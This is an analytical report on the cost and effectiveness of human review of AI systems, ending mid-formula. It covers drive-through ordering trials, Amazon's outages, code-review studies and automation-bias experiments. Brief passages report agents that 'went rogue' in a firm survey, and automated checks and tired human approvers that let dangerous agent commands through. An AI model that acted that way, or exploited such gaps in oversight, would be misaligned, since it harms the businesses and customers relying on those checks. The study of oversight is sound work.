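The most obvious cost of human review is reviewers' time. Another is the loss from making customers or colleagues wait. The company also has to build the approval step, including the screen where reviewers see each case and the rules that send cases there. It must keep records of who approved what, which auditors will ask for. It has to maintain the connection to other software too, since a change to the payment system can stop approved refunds from going through.

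Suppose the online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and an employee checks 10% of them, at two minutes each and £20 an hour. Waiting costs the shop an average of 10p per reviewed request, mostly because some customers write to ask where their money is. Building the approval step cost £30,000, which the shop spreads over three years. Records cost £3,000 a year and maintenance £8,000. The table compares this shop with a smaller one and with one that reviews every request.

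| Annual cost | 100 requests a day, 10% reviewed | 1,000 a day, 10% reviewed | 1,000 a day, all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | £2,400 | £24,300 | £243,300 |
| Delay | £400 | £3,700 | £36,500 |
| Building the approval step | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Records | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Maintenance | £8,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Total | £23,800 | £49,000 | £300,800 |
| Cost per review | £6.52 | £1.34 | £0.82 |

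Reviewers' time is about a tenth of the cost at the small shop and about four-fifths at the shop that reviews everything. A company that reports only its reviewers' wages may therefore omit most of the cost or very little of it, depending on how many cases it reviews.

### Presto's off-site workers

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings from October 2022 to May 2023, the company told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found this claim false for the version that used Presto's own technology. The software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. The software then confirmed the order aloud. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June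 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

Presto had also advertised "non-intervention" rates of more than 95%, but these counted only interventions by the restaurant's employees. In December 2023, after learning of the investigation, Presto disclosed that the average for its own technology was 85%. Most of the restaurants still had the original version. For every 100 orders at one of these restaurants, off-site workers would therefore have entered all 100, and restaurant employees would also have stepped in for about 15. Because Presto employed the off-site workers, the restaurant could reasonably have concluded that the system handled 85% of its orders alone.

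The SEC order doesn't give the cost of these workers. If each customer's order took one minute of a worker's time, the labor would cost 10 cents per order at $6 an hour, compared with 30 cents for a restaurant employee paid $18 an hour. Moving the work abroad can make it much cheaper without automating any more of it. Presto also had to hire, train and supervise the workers. Delay mattered too. In January 2022 an executive wrote that Presto would switch to its own system only once it matched its supplier's accuracy and speed.

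In the original version, workers entered the orders themselves, so they were doing the task rather than reviewing it. The 70% in the later version is closer to a review rate, but it may overstate how often the software needed help. Presto's chief executive, Lefevre, thought that workers stepped in too often and were "artificially repressing the efficiency of the AI", according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. This is plausible, since a worker who expects a mistake may take over before the software makes one. But if workers wait longer, more wrong orders will reach the kitchen, and the restaurant will pay for them.

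The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but did not fine it, and Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) also describes the settlement as non-monetary. The SEC objected only to what Presto had told investors about its use of human workers, not to the use itself. A company that advertises an automation rate should therefore say which workers' labor the rate excludes.

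### The McDonald's and IBM trial

McDonald's reported much less human involvement in its own drive-through trial. In June 2021 its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told investors that a voice-ordering system at ten Chicago restaurants got about 85% of orders right and that employees had to take over about one order in five. IBM bought the McDonald's unit behind the system later that year, and the trial grew to more than 100 US restaurants. In 2022 analysts at the investment firm BTIG put the system's accuracy in the low 80s and said McDonald's needed 95%. In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would end the trial by 26 July, but said it still expected to use voice ordering in future.

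The two figures from 2021 are hard to combine because it is unclear whether the 85% accuracy was measured before or after employees corrected orders. Out of 1,000 orders, employees would have taken over about 200. If the 85% describes finished orders, 150 customers still received the wrong order. If it describes the software's own attempts, employees may have corrected most of those 150 errors before anyone cooked the food. The restaurant's costs would be much higher in the first case, since it would pay for both the employees' help and the mistakes.

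An intervention rate of 20% also doesn't mean that the restaurant saved 80% of the work, because somebody has to notice when the system needs help. An employee who listens to every order through a headset doesn't have to type most of them but still has to follow them all. If the system reliably alerts an employee when it can't handle an order, the employee can do something else in the meantime. Kempczinski also said that employees had to learn not to jump in, the same problem Lefevre later described at Presto.

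McDonald's did not publish a final accuracy figure or the cost of its employees' interventions, so outsiders cannot tell whether review made the system too expensive. Wrong orders, slow service or the price of the technology could each have been enough to end the trial. Speech recognition has improved since then, so neither restaurant case is a good guide to how often a current system would need human help.

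### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shop showed customers the wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, its website and app failed for almost six hours, leaving customers unable to pay, see prices or open their accounts. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to Downdetector. Business Insider, which saw internal documents, put the number of lost orders at 120,000 on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March, according to the broadcaster NDTV.

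Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. The newspaper also reported that, under a new rule in the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that a reference to AI-assisted changes was removed from the document before the meeting.

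Amazon disputes much of this. In its published reply, it wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI, and told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off. It also says that the Financial Times corrected some of the newspaper's initial claims. Because the sign-off rule comes from a press report that Amazon denies, it is not an established example of mandatory review.

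Amazon's explanation of the one AI-related incident is a little strained. The company says the cause was "unrelated to AI", but also that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. As in the Meta incident, a person made the harmful change after getting bad advice from AI. Checking the code for errors might not have helped, because the code could do exactly what the engineer intended. A colleague who knew the wiki was out of date would have been more useful.

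The evidence is better for a broader set of checks. NDTV, again citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work, document each change in an internal tool and pass automated checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* includes a statement in which Amazon disputed the sign-off rule but not the reset. Amazon's positions on the two are compatible because the reset covered changes to critical systems whether or not an engineer had used AI.

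A rule that covers all changes also makes more sense than one limited to AI-assisted changes. According to the documents, Amazon's AI tool Q contributed to the outage on 2 March, while the one on 5 March followed a change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process. If so, a rule limited to AI-assisted changes would have addressed only about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. The larger outage, on 5 March, is also a poor argument for adding reviewers, since the change skipped an approval process Amazon already had. Software that blocks unapproved changes might have prevented it with no extra review.

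Amazon has not published the cost of the reset, but a rough estimate is possible. If engineers changed each of the 335 systems ten times a week and two reviewers each spent half an hour on every change, the reviews would take about 43,600 hours over 13 weeks and cost $4.4 million at $100 an hour. If Amazon loses $2 of profit on each lost order, the outage on 5 March cost it $12.6 million. The reviewers' time would pay for itself if the reset prevented about one such outage every nine months. The true loss may be smaller, because some customers will have reordered the next day.

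This calculation leaves out delay, which at Amazon was partly deliberate. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, called the measures "controlled friction". Slowing risky changes gives people time to notice problems, but it also delays repairs and improvements. The delay is worse when experienced reviewers are scarce. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The Financial Times had earlier reported that engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, a claim Amazon also disputes.

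Amazon confirms one review requirement, the peer review for access to live systems that it introduced after the Kiro incident. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents. Both details affect the cost, because senior engineers' time is expensive and agents may request access far more often than people do.

### Legal duties, company rules and poor performance

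No law appears to have required the checks in any of these three cases. At Presto and McDonald's, people stepped in because the software could not take enough orders correctly by itself. At Amazon, managers adopted the checks as company rules after outages and could withdraw them.

How the cost of review changes depends on the reason for it. Companies should spend less on correcting poor performance as the technology improves. Presto's reported rate fell from 100% to 70% with one new version. Reviews required by a company rule should also cost less if managers relax the rule as errors become rarer, although they may be reluctant to remove a safeguard they introduced after an embarrassing failure. But under a law such as California's SB 1120, a clinician would still have to decide every refusal on medical grounds even if an insurer's software never made a mistake, so the insurer could reduce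 the cost only by refusing less often or deciding faster.

Estimates from one kind of review can therefore mislead when applied to another. An insurer, for example, could learn almost nothing about its future spending on clinicians from a fall in drive-through interventions.

### Gartner's forecast and IBM's figures on returns

Surveys cover many more companies than these cases do, but the two sets of figures that people cite most often do not measure review.

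In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, which is still a year away. It gave rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls as possible reasons. Its announcement also included a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a webinar in January 2025, which asked how much their organisations had invested in agents. Of these, 19% reported significant investments, 42% conservative ones and 8% none, while the rest were waiting or unsure. The poll did not measure cancellations, so the 40% figure is the judgement of Gartner's analysts and not a survey result.

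Even if the forecast proves right, it will not show that review was too expensive, because the "rising costs" behind a cancellation could include model fees and maintenance as well as review. Suppose an agent saves a company £100,000 a year but costs £50,000 in model fees, £45,000 in maintenance and £20,000 in review. The company loses £15,000 a year and cancels the project. It would have made £5,000 a year without review, but it could have kept review and made £10,000 if the model fees had been half as high.

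In 2025, IBM's research arm and the consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives, who reported that 25% of their companies' AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the past few years and that 16% had spread across the whole company. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including projects that began before most companies had agents. It also measured returns against expectations, so a profitable project could fall short if its managers had promised too much.

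The 16% figure is even less informative about review, because many useful systems have no reason to spread. An agent that matches invoices might work perfectly for years without being used outside the finance department. IBM did not ask how many hours people spent checking output, so readers cannot separate the cost of review from the effects of poor data, low demand or a weak business case. IBM also sells AI software and consulting, so it has an interest in promoting AI and in showing that companies need help with it.

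Records of employees' computer use don't rely on executives' opinions, but they also don't isolate the time spent reviewing AI output. Roytburg cites an analysis by the monitoring company ActivTrak of 164,000 workers. After they adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled and their time on focused work fell by 9%. Some of the extra messages may have been requests to check AI output and others may have had nothing to do with AI, but a log of open applications doesn't show which were which.

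### Surveys of incidents and fines

More recent surveys ask about the harm that review is meant to prevent. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey, apparently connected to the AI software company Dataiku, in which most firms said that an agent going rogue had affected their business or customers. Like a count of incidents, this result doesn't give a failure rate. A firm has the same 55% chance of at least one incident whether its agents go wrong once in 100,000 cases and it handles 80,000, or once in 1,000 cases and it handles 800. The two rates would justify very different amounts of review. "Gone rogue" is also vague and could cover anything from a deleted database to a badly worded email.

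In a survey that *Compliance Week* covered in November 2026, compliance teams that skipped checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that did the checks (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*). The survey cannot show that checking caused the difference, because the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

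Company size is one likely difference between teams that check AI output and teams that don't. Large companies face more rules and may have less time to check each answer. Suppose regulators fine 20% of large multinationals and 2% of smaller companies each year, and checking has no effect on fines. If the large companies employ 80% of the teams that skip checks but only 20% of the teams that check, about 16.4% of the first group and 5.6% of the second will report a fine. The ratio is nearly three to one, as in the survey, even though checking made no difference.

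The fine may also have come before the skipped checks, since a team busy dealing with a regulator may skip them to save time. Respondents who admit to skipping checks may also be more candid about fines. On the other hand, a company may check more carefully after a fine, in which case some careful teams would have past fines and the survey would understate the benefit of checking. Comparing similar companies before and after they introduced checks would be more convincing. The survey would also be more useful if it counted only fines that resulted from an AI error.

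A ratio does not show how much a company should spend on checks. Cutting the yearly chance of a fine from 3% to 1% and cutting it from 30% to 10% are both threefold reductions. If the average fine is £100,000 and checking causes the whole difference, the first cut saves an average of £2,000 a year and the second saves £20,000. A company that spends £10,000 a year on checks would lose money on them in the first case if fines were its only concern.

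*Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) may describe the same survey. The respondents worked in sustainability, compliance, safety and law at multinational companies, and 40% of compliance teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Wright mentions that Enhesa, which sells information on regulations, tracked 22,000 regulatory changes last year. Most companies need to follow only a fraction of these, but reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 3,700 hours, so it is easy to see why teams use AI. If Enhesa ran the survey, it has a commercial reason to warn against relying on AI without experts.

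### The study of 86 deployed systems

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, is the most detailed survey of how companies limit their agents. It draws on responses from 306 practitioners and on 20 case studies. Of the 86 surveyed systems that were already in use or in pilot projects, about 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

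This is good evidence that many companies tightly limited their agents' autonomy, but the exact share is uncertain. Even a random sample of 86 systems would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and this sample was not random. The figure is also a year old, and newer agents can often work alone for longer.

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of how long human review takes. A person may need five seconds to approve a refund that an agent prepared in eight steps, but an hour to review a contract that another agent drafted in eight steps. Both agents would fall into the same group. A low step limit may also reflect a short task rather than a lack of trust, since the refund agent in the earlier example needs only four steps to finish.

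Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of the systems depended mainly on people to evaluate them. This expense is separate from that of approving individual actions, because evaluation can happen during development or on a sample of past cases. A company could therefore require no approvals and still pay people to judge its agent's answers. Comparing the two expenses would require survey data on the hours spent on each and the number of cases the agent handled in the same period.

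## Studies of how long reviewers take and what they catch

Whether human review is worth its cost depends mainly on how long a reviewer spends on each case and what share of the errors they catch. Researchers have begun to measure both. The best data on time come from studies of professional documents and software. Most of the data on errors come from studies of doctors and programmers, who accepted many of the wrong suggestions they saw.

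### Review and redo times in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test comparing AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts ranked the models' work against a professional's without being told which was which. For the 220 tasks in the public set, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work, at a cost of $361. An expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version, at a cost of $86. Software recorded the review times, while the professionals estimated their own working times and other experts checked the estimates.

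The researchers then calculated what would happen if a professional tried the model once, reviewed the result and redid the whole task by hand whenever the result was not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time (109 minutes), w is the share of results that are good enough, and H is the time to do the task by hand (404 minutes). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the professional 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, 11% less than working without the model. The older GPT-4o beat the professional 12.5% of the time, and the expected time with it is about 464 minutes, longer than doing the task by hand.

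The published calculations stop at GPT-5, released in 2025, but the formula can also be applied to a better model. If 90% of its results were good enough, the expected time would fall to about 154 minutes. If all of them were, it would still be about 113 minutes, nearly all of it review. Although GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, a professional who reviews everything at this pace can work at most about 3.6 times faster than one working without a model.

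The 109 minutes are only a rough guide to review in a company. Unlike an employee checking a draft, the experts had to justify their rankings in detail, but they could also compare the draft with another version of the same work, which an employee usually cannot do. The formula also understates the model's usefulness. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so a company would often use or correct it instead of starting again.

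The formula is too generous in other respects. It assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, although two experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. The experts judged about 3% of the GPT-5 work that lost a comparison to be catastrophic.

### Time spent reviewing AI-written code

Programmers normally propose a change to shared software in a pull request, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on these reviews. Compared with the time before AI-written code, about 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19%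 said they did so less often. Changes too large to review comfortably had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%.

These answers rely on memory, and only 9% of the developers who received the survey responded, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. The survey also has no figure for weekly hours before AI, so nobody can tell how many of the six to ten hours AI added.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records, which don't depend on people's memory. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had roughly tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by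 a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled changes with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. This elapsed time includes periods when nobody was working on the change. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on a change on Monday and another ten on Tuesday, the record shows a day. A company can therefore use the 20% to estimate delay, but cannot multiply it by an hourly wage to find the cost of review.

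Studies of public software projects are less consistent. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' changes reached the main code faster than people's in every month studied. But a fast merge may mean an easy review or no review. In May 2025, 34% of the projects that accepted agents' changes merged all of them unreviewed. That share fell to 13% by February 2026. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, but He and colleagues found no difference.

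*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects, about 80% of changes without signs of AI use received a review. AI-assisted changes were reviewed less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. This suggests that a few very productive contributors, who merge a lot of AI code without review, account for most of the gap.

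AI-written code also changes how reviewers spend their time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who ranked eight activities by the time each takes. Running the code rose from an average rank of about 6.0 for human-written changes to 4.9 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback fell. The ranks don't measure how many minutes this adds, but running code usually requires some setup, so a company should not assume that reviewing an AI-written change means only reading it.

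An experiment that randomly allows or forbids AI could measure its total effect on working time, including review. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried this twice. In the first trial, experienced developers took about 20% longer when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 but considers its results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

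### Experiments on what reviewers catch

To measure what reviewers catch, researchers must know which cases are wrong, so they either plant errors or use questions with known answers. Reviewers missing errors is a problem older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

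A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether a language model's errors mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to the medical publication NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If that difference came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were an average of 28 points lower. The course did not stop the errors from misleading doctors, though it may have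 helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

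The 48 decisions in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong are more relevant to review. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them (65%). When they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 decisions, but when they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with seemingly supportive sources may have been harder. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that a plausible source can persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong answer.

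Employees who approve an agent's actions are in a somewhat different position from doctors who ask for advice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to the employees' situation. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Once in each session, the permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

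This is the most direct evidence on approval of agents' actions, but it comes from a company explaining why it would replace most permission requests with its own automated check. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live customer database would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were supposed to be obvious.

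Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness is a likely explanation, although people who click quickly may also have reached 50 requests more often than careful readers.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such a decline can also happen over months, because people who only supervise a task lose the skill to do it. They trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared when they most need to step in. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a plan with many steps. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. Nobody seems to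 have followed a group of reviewers for long enough to find out whether they do.

### Why a high approval rate can mislead

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The experiment supports this view, but the approval rate alone does not, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The table shows two hypothetical reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests.

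| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests received | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful requests rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

To tell the two apart, a company has to know how many of the requests were harmful.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. This shows that they are willing to say no, and they may well read plans more closely than single commands. But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between 3% and 39% does not measure the difference in attention.

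The approval rate also excludes actions the agent takes without asking. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. If reviewers told the agent to stop asking about harmless commands, a company's approval rate could fall from 97% to 90%, and the company might wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become stricter.

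Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviewers spend less time per case while their approval rate stays the same. This could be a useful warning sign, but practice also makes people faster. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data in performance reviews. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also leave a request open for 30 seconds without reading it.

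### When a review pays for itself

A review saves money on average if

error probability × chance of detection × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of cases, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error caught saves $500. The review is worth 0.02 × 0.60 × $500 = $6 per case. If it takes five minutes and the reviewer costs $60 an hour, the review costs $5 and the company gains $1 per case. The company breaks even if the reviewer catches 50% of the errors, and loses $1 per case if the reviewer catches only 40%, because the benefit falls to $4.

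A company that knows its wage costs but not its reviewers' detection rate therefore cannot tell whether this review is worthwhile, or assume that a longer one would be better. If a two-minute check caught 40% of the errors, it would bring the same $4 benefit for $2, and its gain of $2 per case would be twice that of the five-minute check. For long documents, the average error must cost much more to justify a review. If errors affect one document in five and the review catches 80% of them, a review that costs $86, as in GDPval, pays for itself only if the average error costs more than about $540.

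Catching an error often saves less than the error's full cost. If customers would report half of the wrong invoices anyway and the company could then correct them cheaply, catching that half earlier saves little. The reviewer must also correct the error successfully for the company to avoid the loss.

The simple test leaves out several other things, some of which can reverse the result:

- **Rare large losses.** If one case in 10,000 would also cause a loss of $100,000, catching 60% of those cases is worth another $6 per review. But reviewers may be worse at recognising something they have never seen, and at 10% detection the extra benefit is only $1.
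- **Wrong corrections.** If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct cases and each such change costs $100, the company loses $0.98 per case, which cancels almost all of the $1 gain.
- **Delay.** If waiting for a reviewer costs an average of $1 per case, the gain disappears completely.
- **Legal duties.** A company must carry out a review that the law requires even if it loses money on it.

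An average can also hide how much risk a company is taking. A small firm that could not survive a $100,000 loss may reasonably pay for review even if it costs a few cents more per case than it saves on average, much as people buy insurance.

### Remedies with some evidence

Reviewing fewer, better-chosen cases can improve the result even if reviewers get no better at finding errors. Suppose the agent in the example handles 1,000 cases and makes 20 errors, and a simple rule picks out 200 cases that contain 16 of them. The error rate among these cases is 8%, so each review is worth $24 and still costs $5. Among the other 800 cases, the error rate is only 0.5%, and a review would be worth $1.50. The company should review only the first group, unless the four errors in the second could be disastrous. Such a rule could use the agent's stated confidence.

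In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, an executive at the IT company Cognizant describes moving from having people approve every transaction by its AI agents towards having them review those the system flags. The article gives no error rates, so it shows only that the approach is feasible.

Anthropic has published figures on this kind of selection for its automated check. In its test with paid testers, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those. Asking tired reviewers to approve everything the software has already passed would therefore add very little. But in the earlier post, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. With so few actions, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic advises against replacing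 careful human review of high-stakes systems with the check.

Automated review does not necessarily reduce the burden on human reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviews reported no less difficulty keeping up than others, and slightly more on one measure. This may be because busy reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Respondents found it more helpful when the company supported review properly and when authors checked their own changes before asking a colleague, but the survey did not measure whether either practice caught more errors.

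A second approach is to give the reviewer better evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot show which of the two additions helped. The rating would also mislead doctors if the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake and the light was green, much as supportive-looking sources misled doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

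Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong. They might have abandoned even more if they had seen the AI's answer first, but the study didn't test this. The method is also slow for routine approvals, because the reviewer has to redo much of the agent's work.

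Planting test errors measures the detection rate used in the cost test, though it does not directly improve reviews. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%, so a review in the $500 example is worth $5 to $7, just enough to justify its $5 cost. If they catch 12 of 20, the range is roughly $4 to $8, and the company cannot tell whether the review is worth its cost. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. They must also be harmless if someone approves them. In Anthropic's test, the vendor changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran.

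Limiting reviewers' workload is plausibly justified, but the evidence for it is less direct. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cause a $2,000 loss, and a ten-second check costs about 17 cents. Anthropic found a 17% detection rate early in a session, which would make each check worth 34 cents. At the 5% rate after 50 requests, a check would be worth 10 cents, less than it costs. A company would then do better to rotate reviewers or reduce the number of requests than to pay the same person to continue.

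No trial appears to have tested whether a break restores detection when people review agents' actions. Removing time pressure may not be enough to stop reviewers from accepting wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with an AI tool for examining tissue samples, experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. This happened about as often with a time limit as without one, though the mistakes were larger under time pressure. A company that introduces breaks or daily limits should therefore plant test errors before and after the change to see whether reviewers catch more of them.

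## Repeated tests of agent reliability

The value of human review depends on how often the agent is wrong. A company can estimate this before deployment by giving the agent test tasks with known answers. Many tests run each task only once, so the reported share of tasks passed doesn't show whether the agent would pass the same tasks again.

### What one success rate hides

Suppose two refund agents each pass 90% of a shop's test tasks. The first always passes the same 90% and fails the rest, perhaps because it never applies the extended return period. The second has a 90% chance of passing each task every time it runs. If the shop runs each task five times, the first agent passes 90% of the tasks all five times, but the second does so on only about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

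Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training such agents, gives the usual way to estimate it. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, its score for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Pass^5 is zero because one run failed.

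A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For k = 5, it is 90% for the first refund agent and 99.999% for the second, which reverses their ranking. Pass@k is useful when software can check several attempts and keep a good one. It is a poor measure for refunds because the shop cannot make several payments and then choose the correct one.

Both agents would still get about 100 refunds in 1,000 wrong, but pass^k helps the shop decide what to review. With the first agent, the shop can send every refund that depends on the extension to an employee. No such rule would work for the second agent, but the shop could have it calculate each refund twice before paying and hold those where the answers differ. This check wouldn't help with the first agent, which would make the same mistake twice. If the second agent's errors are independent, both of its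 answers will be wrong only 1% of the time.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University propose twelve measures of reliability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They use the term to mean more than the probability of completing a case correctly, and they try to separate it from the success rate.

Their main measure of consistency is

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks,

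where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. The measure therefore means little without the success rate. For example, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an outcome consistency of 0.761 for a 2024 model that passed only 20.5% of the time.

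With only five runs, luck also makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of passing each task should score 0, but it will happen to pass or fail some tasks four or five times out of five, so it would average 0.2. The preprint's figures are not comparable with the final ones because its formula wrongly scored every task without a unanimous result as 0.

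Other consistency measures compare the types of action an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If an agent passes 80% of tasks normally and 72% when customers phrase their requests differently, it scores 0.9. The researchers calculate robustness separately for reworded instructions, faults such as a tool that fails to respond, and changes in data formats.

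Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches the success rate:

calibration = 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate,

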